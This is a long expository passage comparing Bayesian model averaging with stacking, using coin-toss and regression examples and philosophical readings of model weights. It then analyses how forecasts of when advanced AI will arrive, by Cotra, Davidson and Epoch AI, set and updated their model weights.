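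A Bayesian argument also supports stacking. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* proves that, with enough data, the average loss on the left-out observations approaches the loss a Bayesian would expect on the next observation, so the stacking weights approximately minimize expected loss. The proof covers squared, absolute and log loss. It needs a true process to define the expectation, so it applies to M-complete problems but not to M-open ones. The paper defines M-open problems more strictly than usual, as those where nobody can conceive of a true model.

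The coin models have no parameters to fit, so stacking matches its forecast to the observed share of heads as closely as the range from 0.4 to 0.7 allows. In ten tosses of a fair coin, there is a 55% chance of at most four heads or at least seven, and in either case stacking puts all the weight on one model. The weights are then as concentrated as BMA's can be, but the concentration is due to chance in a short record.

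Suppose a forecaster sets the weights from some tosses of a fair coin and then keeps them fixed for new tosses. The expected log loss per new toss, beyond that of the true coin, is:

| Tosses used to set the weights | BMA | Stacking | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

With ten tosses, stacking does worse than BMA even though both models are false. Equal weights do best because noise in the tosses doesn't affect them, and because an equal blend of these two models happens to forecast 0.55, which is close to the truth. Stacking needs about 100 tosses to match them. If the best blend were very uneven, equal weights would do worse and stacking would match them sooner.

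### Clarke's comparison

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, moved the truth to different positions relative to a fixed list of regression models. His first example has three candidates. One uses the explanatory variables X₁ to X₃, another X₄ to X₆ and the third X₇ to X₉. He simulated 100 observations at a time from four different processes and measured the squared error of the averaged coefficients:

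| Variables in the true process | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ (a candidate) | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄, X₇ | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄, X₁₀ | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| X₁, X₂, X₁₀, X₁₁ | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Stacking does better than BMA when the true process takes variables from more than one candidate, and worse when one candidate is true. BMA also does better in the last row, where the first candidate contains both of the useful variables on the list. No candidate contains X₁₀ or X₁₁, so those variables only add noise that no weighting can remove.

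Even where stacking does better, its error is about ten times what either method achieves with the true model on the list. Part of the reason is that weights that sum to one can't fully combine separate effects. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* gives the example of a process with two unrelated effects and two models that each contain one of them. If the weights must sum to one, the best choice is one half each, which predicts only half of each effect. Weights of 1 and 1 would recover both effects. Such weights work for predicted values, but weights on probability distributions have to sum to one.

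A small difference between the true process and the models on the list can also change which method has the lower error. When the list included the true process, X₁ + X₂ + X₃, BMA had an error of 0.043 and the four versions of stacking had errors from 0.045 to 0.412. Clarke then changed the powers of X₂ and X₃ in the true process to 0.8 and 1.2. BMA's error rose to 6.25, while the best version of stacking had an error of 4.53. With a second list, whose models overlapped more, the errors were 6.25 for BMA and 6.17 for the best version of stacking.

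Clarke concluded that BMA isn't very robust, but the errors he measured probably overstate how badly it predicts. He compared coefficients, which he says amounts to measuring prediction error only if the explanatory variables are independent. A variable and its 0.8th power are closely related, so a model can include the wrong one and still predict fairly well.

Clarke also tried richer lists with every combination of four variables. When the true process was on the list, BMA and the best version of stacking both had an error of 0.14 to two decimals. Their errors differed by at most 0.03 when the true process included squared or product terms that the list lacked.

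In another test, he gave the missing term the same variance as the others and sorted the results by the size of its coefficient. When the missing term was a square root or a variable cut off at zero, BMA's error was less than half that of one version of stacking in the tenth of cases with the smallest coefficients. In the tenth with the largest, stacking's error was 26% to 29% lower than BMA's. When the missing term was a square or a product, BMA had lower error than that version of stacking across the whole range of coefficients.

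Clarke describes his examples as narrow. He suggests first using stacking to find the right region among very different models, then using BMA on similar models from that region, where the remaining bias is small.

### Simulations by Yao and colleagues

Yao and colleagues compared whole forecast distributions, which is closer to the question here. Their simplest example draws data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates have the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. BMA converges to the candidate with mean 3, which has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A blend of the candidates with means 3 and 4, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, has the right mean but is slightly too wide, and its divergence is about 0.01 nats.

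In the simulations, stacking had a better log score than BMA except in extremely small samples. Stacking never recovers the true distribution, which is normal with mean 3.4, because no mixture of the candidates matches it exactly.

The researchers then added copies of the candidate with mean 4, keeping the sample at 15 observations. BMA gave each copy its own prior probability, so the total weight on that forecast rose and BMA's scores fell. Stacking's forecasts didn't change, because adding a copy doesn't make any new combination of forecasts possible. A forecaster using BMA could avoid the problem by splitting one model's prior probability among the copies, but would first have to identify which models are near-copies.

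A regression example used 15 variables with mostly weak effects, samples of 5 to 200 observations and 100 repetitions. In one version, each of the 15 models contained a single variable, so every model was false. Stacking seemed to do best, even in small samples. BMA did better than choosing a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew, as one would expect if BMA was putting more of its weight on one model.

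In the other version, the first model contained one variable, the second contained two, and so on up to the full model, which was true. BMA did much worse than the other averaging methods in the larger samples, even though it should do best when a candidate is true. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the wide priors for the coefficients, which had a standard deviation of 10. With 200 observations, such a prior lowers a model's log marginal likelihood by roughly 5 nats per coefficient, so BMA can give more weight to a model that leaves out a weak but real effect. With enough data the full model should still get most of the weight, but the simulations stopped at 200 observations. BMA's optimality when a candidate is true therefore gives little protection in a limited sample with a carelessly chosen prior.

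Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples. Yao and colleagues found its approximation poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

They also tested a model that estimates the weights and the candidates' own parameters together, the most direct form of Minka's remedy. With three candidates and 4 to 50 observations, it predicted worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long. The true process added three effects together, which no mixture of the candidates could reproduce, so this is weak evidence against the remedy in general. But it suggests that a small sample can have too little data to estimate everything at once.

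### When combining doesn't help

Combining needs a record of many scored predictions. On a fair coin, the best blend's expected lead over the 0.4 model is 0.0204 nats per toss, with a standard deviation of about 0.20 nats on a single toss. The total expected lead reaches twice its standard deviation only after about 400 tosses. With a shorter record, a forecaster often couldn't tell whether the blend was better. The methods can also perform almost equally well, as BMA and the best version of stacking did on Clarke's lists with every combination of four variables.

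A blend's forecast also can't fall outside the range of its components' forecasts. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time, the best blend of the 0.4 and 0.7 models puts all its weight on the 0.4 model. BMA reaches the same forecast, and both lose 0.022 nats per toss compared with forecasting 0.3, however much data they have. Adding very different models can extend the range, but each one also adds a weight to estimate.

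A forecaster who doesn't know whether combining is worthwhile can apply the bound again with two candidates, ordinary BMA and BMA on the blends, each with half the prior. The total loss is then at most 0.69 nats above that of the better method. Over 1,000 tosses, this approach loses 2.7 nats on the fair coin and 1.3 on the 0.4 coin. Waxman and colleagues make a similar argument for choosing between BMA and their online version of stacking.

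Yao and colleagues would rather avoid the choice by building a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, though they admit this can be difficult. Riha and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this approach in *To select or not to select*. They considered two regressions, one with an effect and one without it, and compared selection, BMA, stacking, and always using the full model. The full model overfitted when the true effect was small, but it had the best expected performance over the range of effects studied.

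For the coin, the larger model puts a flat prior on the chance of heads. It loses 3.2 nats over 500 heads and 500 tails, compared with 2.0 for BMA on the blends, but it can also learn that a coin lands heads 30% of the time.

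## What can a model's weight mean if no model is true?

Suppose a coin has landed heads 51 times in 100 tosses, and the only two candidate models give heads a probability of 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.75 model by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. There are two more heads than tails, so even prior odds become 9 to 1, and BMA gives the 0.75 model a weight of 0.9. Yet hardly anyone who saw this record would think the coin had a 75% chance of heads. A forecaster who is sure that both models are false has a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of zero in each, so it is unclear what has a probability of 90%.

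The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem, and points out in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) that it involves a contradiction. If someone's background knowledge implies that a model is false, the axioms of probability require them to give it a probability of 0 of being true, so giving it a positive probability breaks the axioms.

Vassend argues that scientists are often in this position. One of his examples is a formula that predicts a tropical storm's maximum wind speed from its minimum pressure. The formula rests on physically impossible idealizations, so it is false whatever the values of its parameters. Linguists who infer family trees of languages likewise assume that languages split instantly and stay separate forever, though they know this is wrong.

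A model's weight could mean at least four things: the probability that the model is true, the probability that it is true if one of the candidates is, the probability that it is the closest candidate to the truth, or its share in a combined prediction.

### The probability that the model is true

In the standard Bayesian reading, a model's weight is the forecaster's degree of belief that the model is true. Steel lists "readily interpretable" model probabilities among BMA's advantages, and this reading works in the M-closed case, where one of the candidates is true. When no candidate is true, the weights that BMA calculates differ from the forecaster's beliefs. Gelman and Shalizi write that most statisticians don't believe their models, so their prior belief in the whole set of candidates "is not 1 but 0".

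They compare the scientist to an employer who can't fully supervise an employee. The employee is an imaginary reasoner who is certain that one of the candidate models is exactly right and learns only through Bayes' theorem. The scientist has no such certainty and has to check the results.

### Adding "none of these"

One possible repair is to add a candidate that says none of the listed models is true, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. Some statement on the list must then be true, so the credences can add up to one without contradiction. But the forecaster also has to update them, and Bayes' theorem now reads

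$$p(k \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid k)\,p(k)}{\sum_j p(\text{data} \mid j)\,p(j) + p(\text{data} \mid \text{none})\,p(\text{none})}$$

where the sum covers the listed models. The forecaster can choose a prior for "none", but has no value for p(data | none), the probability of the data if every listed model is false. A coin whose chance of heads is neither 0.25 nor 0.75 might be fair, or might land heads 90% of the time, and these possibilities give the record very different probabilities.

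Suppose the forecaster gives the catch-all a prior probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between the two models. If "none of these" means a fair coin, the 51 heads in 100 tosses raise the catch-all's probability to 99.99%, and the 0.75 model's falls below 0.0001. If it means a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the catch-all's probability falls to practically zero and the 0.75 model's stays at 0.9. The phrase "none of these" doesn't specify which coin to use.

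The statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, in an exchange that appears in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014). Barnard said that we can never list every possible hypothesis, and that once we allow for one we haven't thought of, "we lose the normalizing factor of the probability". That factor, the denominator in the formula above, cancels when we compare two listed models, so the 0.75 model is still favored 9 to 1 whatever the unlisted hypotheses are. But without it, we can't tell whether the two models together have nearly all the probability or almost none. Savage granted that a complete list isn't always possible.

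Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, apply the same requirement to much simpler hypotheses. "The population mean is not 100" has no Bayes factor, they write, because it makes no definite predictions. In their example, two teams test whether women and men differ in working memory, using the same data from 40 women and 40 men, which show a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. One team's alternative hypothesis allows for anything from tiny differences to large ones, while the other's predicts moderate ones. The Bayes factor favors no difference by 3.0 to 1 for the first team and 4.0 to 1 for the second. Morey and colleagues consider both choices of alternative reasonable. A catch-all leaves much more open than the size of one difference, so reasonable people could disagree about its likelihood by far more than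 these teams do.

A forecaster could define the catch-all precisely, for example as a flat prior over every chance of heads. It would then have a marginal likelihood, but it would be just another model and would still exclude some possibilities, such as a coin whose tosses influence each other. Gelman and Shalizi add that even a catch-all with a known likelihood would generally have a substantial effect on the posterior, so forecasters can't ignore it.

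The catch-all doesn't help someone who is certain that the listed models are false. Sprenger (2019) explains in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* that this person would have to put all the probability on the catch-all from the start. Every listed model would then have a probability of zero before and after seeing the data, so the probabilities couldn't distinguish a good approximation from a bad one.

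### Checking the models from outside

A forecaster can discover that both coin models are bad without specifying an alternative model or assigning a likelihood to "none of these". If the chance of heads were 0.75, getting 51 or fewer heads in 100 tosses would happen about once in 5 million tries. If it were 0.25, getting 51 or more would be even rarer.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend checks of this kind, in which the analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and looks for ways the real data differ from the simulated ones. They compare this to physics at the start of the 20th century, when anomalies such as Mercury's orbit showed that Newton's theory had problems before anyone had a replacement.

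Gelman and his coauthors also describe using checks in their own research on income and voting in the United States. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey answers showed that this didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state. The revised model showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

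The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *The Butler, The Maid, And The Bayes Factor* gives an extreme example of what posterior probabilities can miss. A billion zombies all turn out to be hungry. One hypothesis gives each zombie a 25% chance of being hungry, and the other allows any chance from 0 to 25%, all equally plausible. The Bayes factor is 1,000,000,001 in favor of exactly 25%, because 25% is the highest chance either hypothesis allows. With even prior odds, the 25% hypothesis would get a weight of almost exactly 1, even though it fits the data hopelessly badly.

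In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) agree with Gelman and Shalizi that analysts must check their models, but they want to keep Bayesian confirmation as the main method of inference. Their humble Bayesian still calculates how strongly the data support each model, then asks whether the result can reasonably support conclusions about the real world. Both sides would reject the two coin models. They disagree about how far to rely on the probabilities when the models are false but not obviously bad. A check tests how well a model fits the data, so it can't settle what the model's weight means.

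### The probability that it is true if one of them is

Sprenger solves this by making every probability in a Bayesian analysis conditional on the set of candidate models. The weight of 0.9 is then the credence someone would have in the 0.75 model after supposing that one of the two models correctly describes the coin. They don't have to believe the supposition.

Sprenger starts with likelihoods, which people already calculate by supposing that a model is true. The chance of two sixes in two rolls of a fair die is 1/36, even if no perfectly fair die exists. We suppose that the die is fair and set our degree of belief in two sixes to the chance they would then have. We can do this even if we know that the actual die is loaded. Sprenger extends this reasoning from the probability of data to the prior and posterior probabilities of models.

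The textbook definition of conditional probability fails when the condition has a probability of zero. It divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability of the condition, which gives 0/0. Sprenger therefore treats supposing that the condition is true as more basic than the ratio.

This reading fits BMA's formula exactly, because the formula uses only the models' prior probabilities within the set and their likelihoods, and both make sense under the supposition. So 0.9 is a correct answer to this question even if the coin is fair.

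But the answer may not be useful, because everything that follows from it is conditional too. BMA's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. Someone who thinks that neither model describes the coin has no reason to bet at those odds. Sprenger accepts this and compares the forecaster to an engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball from gravity alone and then has to allow for air resistance. How far to trust a model's output depends on how well the model captures the causes that matter, which can't be determined from the model itself. He leaves open how to get from the conditional probability to an actual one, and says that users of other kinds of models face the same question.

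The prior is also harder to justify when it rests on a false supposition. Vassend objects that Sprenger doesn't explain how to evaluate such probabilities, for example how likely each of the two coin models would be if one of them had to be true. Sprenger replies that he wants to leave room for different rational answers, as subjective Bayesians do with any prior.

According to Vassend, Morey and colleagues (2013) recommend odds instead of probabilities because someone who states odds doesn't have to claim that any model is true. Vassend asks what odds of 5 to 1 could mean between two models that are neither true nor false. This objection is stronger against posterior odds than against Bayes factors. A Bayes factor only compares how well two models predicted the data, so its meaning is clear without any claim about truth. But a model's weight also depends on prior odds, which have to be odds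 that something is the case.

### The probability that it is the closest

BMA's weights end up on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence, so a weight might be read as the probability that a model is that candidate. The statistician David Rossell suggested this on Andrew Gelman's blog in 2013, calling the posterior probability a proxy for the chance that a model approximates the truth better than any other in the set. He described the statement as purely informal.

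Vassend develops a version of this idea. If one candidate is always strictly closest to the truth, the probabilities of being closest can add up to one even when all the candidates are false. The probabilities of being approximately true need not add up to one, because several models could be approximately true, or none. Vassend had already concluded in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (2016) that an absolute notion of approximate truth is hard to reconcile with Bayesianism, but that comparisons of closeness can be made to fit.

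The likelihood is again the problem. The 0.75 model is closer than the 0.25 model, by KL divergence, whenever the true chance of heads is above one half. That includes chances of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.9, which give the record very different probabilities, but BMA uses only the probability at 0.75. If every chance of heads was equally plausible before the tosses, 51 heads in 100 favor a chance above one half by about 1.4 to 1 rather than 9 to 1, so the probability that the 0.75 model is closer is 58%.

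Vassend recognizes this problem and criticizes the statistician Stephen Walker for combining a prior about which model is closest with a likelihood calculated as if the model were true. In Vassend's own version, the probability belongs to the model itself and expresses how likely the model is to be closest. This gives the prior a consistent meaning, but multiplying it by the model's ordinary likelihood seems to bring back the mismatch he found in Walker. He says in his conclusion that his interpretation may sometimes require a different measure of evidence and an alternative to Bayes' theorem for updating. His account of what a weight can mean before the data arrive therefore doesn't explain what BMA's weight of 0.9 means afterward.

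The answer also depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose an engineer wants a straight line that approximates the true relationship between a storm's pressure and its wind speed, and knows that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure. If the line will help design a storm-resistant building, the largest error matters most, and Vassend shows that some very steep lines can't be the closest. If closeness instead means the smallest distance between the line and the true curve at any point, every line that crosses the curve is perfectly close, and steep lines become more likely to be closest. Vassend concludes that the right probabilities depend partly on the user's goals. BMA's weights don't adjust to those goals, because the ordinary likelihood always favors models with low KL divergence.

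Vassend also argues that this reading is equivalent to a conditional one. He takes the closest model to be the one that is true in the possible world most like ours where some candidate is true. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, considers the intuition basically correct but says the technical details need correction.

The coin shows that the equivalence holds for only one way of supposing that one of the two models is true. If one of them had to describe this coin, the probability that it would have been the 0.75 model is 58%. If one of them did produce the record, the probability that it was the 0.75 model is 90%. BMA computes the second probability. Under that supposition, 51 heads is a very improbable result whichever model produced it, and the formula only works out which model makes it less improbable.

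To calculate the 58%, the forecaster had to use a wider model that allows every possible chance of heads. That model can also forecast the next toss directly, and it gives 0.51. A forecaster who can calculate the probability of closeness therefore often has little need for the original candidates, except perhaps as simple approximations.

### A share in a blend

The weight can also be just a number chosen to improve the forecast. This avoids the contradiction, because nobody has to believe that any of the models is true. For the coin, a weight of 0.52 on the 0.75 model gives a forecast of 0.51, which matches the record. BMA gives that model a much larger weight, 0.9.

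The astronomer David Hogg agreed that no model is true in an absolute sense, but he defended BMA on practical grounds. In a letter to Gelman, he argued that Bayesian averaging gives "the best possible result" if the scientist's aim is to explain or encode the data. Gelman answered the letter in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (Statistical Modeling).

Hogg's claim is easy to test with encoding, because the shortest code for a record with probability p has about log₂(1/p) binary digits. Under BMA, the code for the 100 tosses needs about 120 digits. Under an equal blend of the same two models, fixed before the first toss, it needs only 100. Because of the bound on BMA's log loss, Hogg's claim nearly holds for codes that use one candidate throughout, but it doesn't hold for codes that blend them.

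Gelman replied that BMA sometimes works but that its weights depend heavily on aspects of the priors that can't be tested against the data. He wrote that someone who wants averaged predictions might be "better off optimizing over a predictive error measure directly". Stacking does this, which gives its weights a clear purpose, but a stacking weight of 0.52 doesn't mean that the model has a 52% probability of being true.

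### Four answers about one weight

BMA gives the 0.75 model a weight of exactly 0.9 whenever there are two more heads than tails, however many tosses there were. The table compares four records with this difference. The column for the probability that the 0.75 model is true includes a third candidate, which treats every chance of heads as equally likely, and uses a prior probability of one third for each candidate. For someone certain from the start that the 0.75 model is false, every entry in that column would be zero.

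| Record | True, if one of the two is (BMA's weight) | True, with the third candidate added | Closer to the truth than the 0.25 model | Best-fitting share in a blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heads in 2 tosses | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 51 heads in 100 | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 5,001 heads in 10,000 | 0.90 | practically 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

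After two tosses, BMA's weight is a fair guide to which model is closer to the truth. After 10,000, the 0.75 model is almost certainly false and the two models are nearly equally likely to be the closer one, but the weight is the same. BMA also gives heads a 70% chance on the next toss in every row, even after 10,000 tosses of which almost exactly half were heads.

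## How have AI timeline forecasts weighted their models?

People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive often average several rival models, giving each a percentage weight. Advanced AI hasn't arrived yet, so they can't check the models against past cases and set the weights mostly by judgment. Three works from 2020 to 2023 give their weights in detail: a report by Ajeya Cotra, a report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where both worked, and a review by the research organization Epoch AI. Only Davidson's report has a stated rule, Bayesian model averaging (BMA), for updating the weights with data.

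### Six anchors and a remainder

Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is about transformative AI (TAI), which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a project could afford the computation needed to train such a system. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*, she used six hypotheses, called anchors, that each estimate the computation from something in biology:

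| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Typical estimate (arithmetic operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network with about the brain's processing power | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
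| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the above | All six anchors are much too low | Higher | 10% |

The three neural network versions differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the system is an improvement. The middle version has a weight of 30%, more than any other anchor.

A second part of the model projects when someone could afford each amount of computation, using trends in computing prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend. Together, the two parts give a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100, with a median of 2052.

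Cotra set the weights by judgment, informed by evidence. For example, one argument against the lifetime anchor is that it implies a substantial chance that a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative. Cotra took this problem into account when she gave the anchor a weight of 5%, whereas BMA would have reduced the weight by a formula.

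The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that the required computation is higher than all the anchors suggest, so it is more specific than the catch-all hypothesis from the previous section. If this remainder adds nothing to the chance of transformative AI by 2050, the six anchors alone average 52%, and including the remainder lowers that to 47%. There is no weight for the possibility that the anchors are all too high.

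### Weights that respond to data

Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort and computing went into the field each year and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

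Davidson's models, which he calls update rules, treat AI research as a series of trials, such as calendar years, that might each have produced AGI. The chance of success is the same in every trial but unknown, so each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of it. With his preferred settings, a rule that starts with a chance of 1/N gives the next trial a chance of 1/(N + n) after n failures. A rule that starts at 1% therefore falls to 1/164, or 0.6%, after the 64 years from 1956 to 2020.

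Multiplying the chances of failure in successive trials gives the probability of the whole record, and most of the terms cancel:

$$p(\text{no AGI in } n \text{ trials}) = \frac{N-1}{N-1+n}$$

This is the rule's marginal likelihood, so Bayes' theorem can turn initial weights into updated ones. In one of Davidson's examples, three rules start with equal weight:

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Initial weight | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036, if none by 2020 |
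|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.123 | 33% | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| 1/100 | 0.607 | 33% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.940 | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

For instance, the weight of the 1/10 rule is 0.123 divided by 1.670, the sum of the three probabilities. The average chance of AGI by 2036 would be 9.5% with equal weights, but the updated weights reduce it to 5.4%.

These changes are small compared with those in the coin examples. After 64 years, the log odds between the two most different rules have moved by only 2.0 nats, and those between the 1/100 and 1/1,000 rules by 0.4 nats. This is because the only evidence is that AGI hasn't arrived, which had a reasonable probability under all three rules.

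However long AGI failed to arrive, the weights in this example would settle at about 0.8%, 9% and 90% instead of all going to one rule, because the three likelihoods approach the ratio 9 to 99 to 999 as n grows. After enough failures, every rule gives nearly the same tiny chance for the next year, so further failures hardly change the weights. The weights in Yang and Zhu's overlapping coin models settled for a similar reason.

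### The weights behind Davidson's forecast

For his own forecast, Davidson used rules that count trials differently. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have worked on AI, or a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. He also included a candidate model in which AGI is impossible.

He set the initial weights "using intuition", based on how plausible each rule was before taking into account that AGI hadn't arrived by 2020. Otherwise he would have counted that fact twice, once in choosing the weights and again in updating them.

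Davidson also tested several rules one at a time against a calendar-year rule with a first-trial chance of 1/300, giving each of the two a weight of 50% at the start. Working backward from the results of those tests gives approximate updated weights for his central forecast:

| Rule | Initial weight | Approximate weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 32% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 25% |
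| Computation (three versions) | 30% | 30% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% |

The central forecast is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years without AGI changed each of these four weights by at most about 5 percentage points, so the forecast still depends mostly on the initial judgment.

The data change the weights even less in Davidson's low-end forecast, which gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. The initial weights are 50% on calendar years, 30% on researcher-years and 20% on AGI being impossible. Davidson notes that the probability of no AGI by 2020 was 0.94, 0.90 and 1 under these candidates, so the updated weights are about 50%, 29% and 21%. His high-end forecast of 18% puts 80% of the weight on researcher-years and computation, assumes that both grow faster, and uses a higher first-trial chance.

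The update can be larger for more optimistic rules. In one of the two-rule tests, the weight on a rule based on computation fell from 50% to 23%, which means the rule had implied roughly a 75% chance of AGI by 2020. But a forecaster can avoid most of this penalty by starting to count trials later. One computation rule starts counting only when AI developers first use 10²¹ operations to develop a system, which happened shortly before 2020. It therefore included few failures, and its weight rose from 50% to 55% in the same kind of test. Its forecast for 2036 was also among the highest. How much the data can lower a rule's weight thus depends partly on a start date that the forecaster chooses.

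### The argument for updating

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind because fixed weights led to contradictory probabilities, which he illustrates with an example involving a red button.

Suppose that under one theory, each press of a button has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under another, the button never makes a sound. Alex gives each theory a weight of 50% and never changes the weights. Alex therefore puts the chance of a sound at 25% on every press, and the chance of silence on the first three presses at 0.75³, or 42%. But Alex also gives a 50% chance to the theory that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%.

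Updating the weights after each press removes the contradiction. The weight on the first theory falls to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two. The chances of a sound on the three presses are then 25%, 17% and 10%, so the chance of three silent presses is 56%. That equals the 50% chance that the button is always silent plus half of the 12.5% chance of three silent presses under the first theory.

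The argument works because the same theory holds for every press. In an earlier version of the example, God flips a coin once to decide how the button will behave. If God flipped it again before each press, fixed weights would be correct, and Alex would be wrong to give permanent silence a 50% chance. BMA corresponds to the single flip and a blend to the repeated flips. Davidson's argument therefore shows that a forecaster must update weights that represent credences in a single correct rule, but not that a forecast should use such weights.

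### The candidate that says AGI is impossible

A general catch-all has no definite likelihood, but "AGI is impossible" does. It gives a probability of 1 to every year without AGI, so its weight rises as long as AGI fails to arrive. If it starts at 20% and the rest of the weight is on a calendar-year rule, its weight in 2020 depends on that rule's first-trial chance:

| First-trial chance of the other rule | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
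|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |

Beyond a certain point, making the rule more optimistic lowers the forecast, because the rule then fits the record so badly that most of the weight moves to "impossible". Unlike with the three rules in the earlier example, all the weight in this pair eventually moves to one candidate, but slowly. With a first-trial chance of 1/300, the weight on "impossible" would reach one half only after about 900 years without AGI.

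Davidson considered the jump to 67% implausible and took it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial chances below 1/20. That's a sensible check, but it means he also revised his candidates when he disliked the result of an update. He says openly that he sometimes used his view of what a reasonable forecast would be to constrain the inputs.

### Correct, but not literally believed

Davidson interprets his weights in the standard Bayesian way. He gives each rule a weight "in proportion to my confidence that it is correct" and describes the probabilities in the report as reasonable degrees of belief.

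In a footnote, Davidson writes that treating AI research as a series of trials is "not literally true", but defends it as a useful framework that can approximate other reasonable forecasts. He gives a combined weight of 25% to two computation rules that use Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, even though he says, "I don't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses". He calls them useful anchors for thinking about the probabilities.

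He could reply that a rule is correct if it gives the right probabilities for when AGI will arrive, even if it describes research inaccurately. An appendix takes roughly this view. It treats each rule simply as a probability distribution over the time, research or computation that AGI will require, and argues that a different type of distribution would probably change the forecast by less than a factor of two. This makes the trials unimportant, but it doesn't explain what makes a distribution correct. AGI will arrive at most once, so there will be no long record of arrivals to compare the distribution with.

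Davidson's weight on "AGI is impossible" also covers the possibility that AGI requires so many separate achievements that a century of research has almost no chance of producing it. He increased the weight to allow for this instead of adding another rule. The two approaches give nearly the same forecast for the next few decades, but the 10% includes more than his credence that AGI is impossible.

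Cotra's weights are also easiest to read as probabilities, because the anchors are competing hypotheses about one quantity and the weights add up to 100% once the remainder is included. But in Epoch AI's wording, each anchor is the hypothesis that the required computation is "roughly" what a lifetime or the whole of evolution used. Such a hypothesis can be true when the exact estimate is wrong, so these weights are closer to probabilities of being approximately right.

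### Eight people and five models

In its 2023 review, Epoch AI asked eight members of its staff to weight five models, including Cotra's and Davidson's. The other three forecast from past shifts to faster economic growth, from the rate of important discoveries in AI, and from when scientists will be able to simulate a whole human brain:

| Model | Chance of advanced AI by 2050 | Average weight | Range of individual weights |
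|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 47% | 50% | 14% to 83% |
| Update rules (Davidson) | 11% | 28% | 8% to 50% |
| Shifts in economic growth | 8% | 16% | 4% to 29% |
| Discoveries in AI | 8% | 3% | 0% to 15% |
| Brain simulation | 25% | 3% | 0% to 7% |

(The individual weights actually average 52% for the biological anchors and 14% for the growth model, but the difference hardly affects the result.)

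The averaged forecast is a 27% chance by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089, but it depends heavily on who sets the weights. Using the figures in the table, the person who gave the biological anchors a weight of 83% would get a chance of about 41% by 2050, while the person who gave them 14% would get about 16%. Nothing in the models' track record could settle that disagreement, because all five forecast something that hasn't happened.

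Epoch AI says that its combined forecasts are even more sensitive to the method of averaging than to the weights, but that isn't true of the chance by 2050. With the average weights, a simple weighted average of the figures in the table gives 29%, while averaging the models' odds geometrically, a method described below, would give about 24%. The method may matter more for the median date or for dates several centuries away.

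Epoch AI asked its staff to estimate how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be "essentially accurate", then rescaled each person's answers to add up to 100%. It warns readers not to take the results too literally as credences, and calls them a rough measure of how trustworthy the team finds each model relative to the others.

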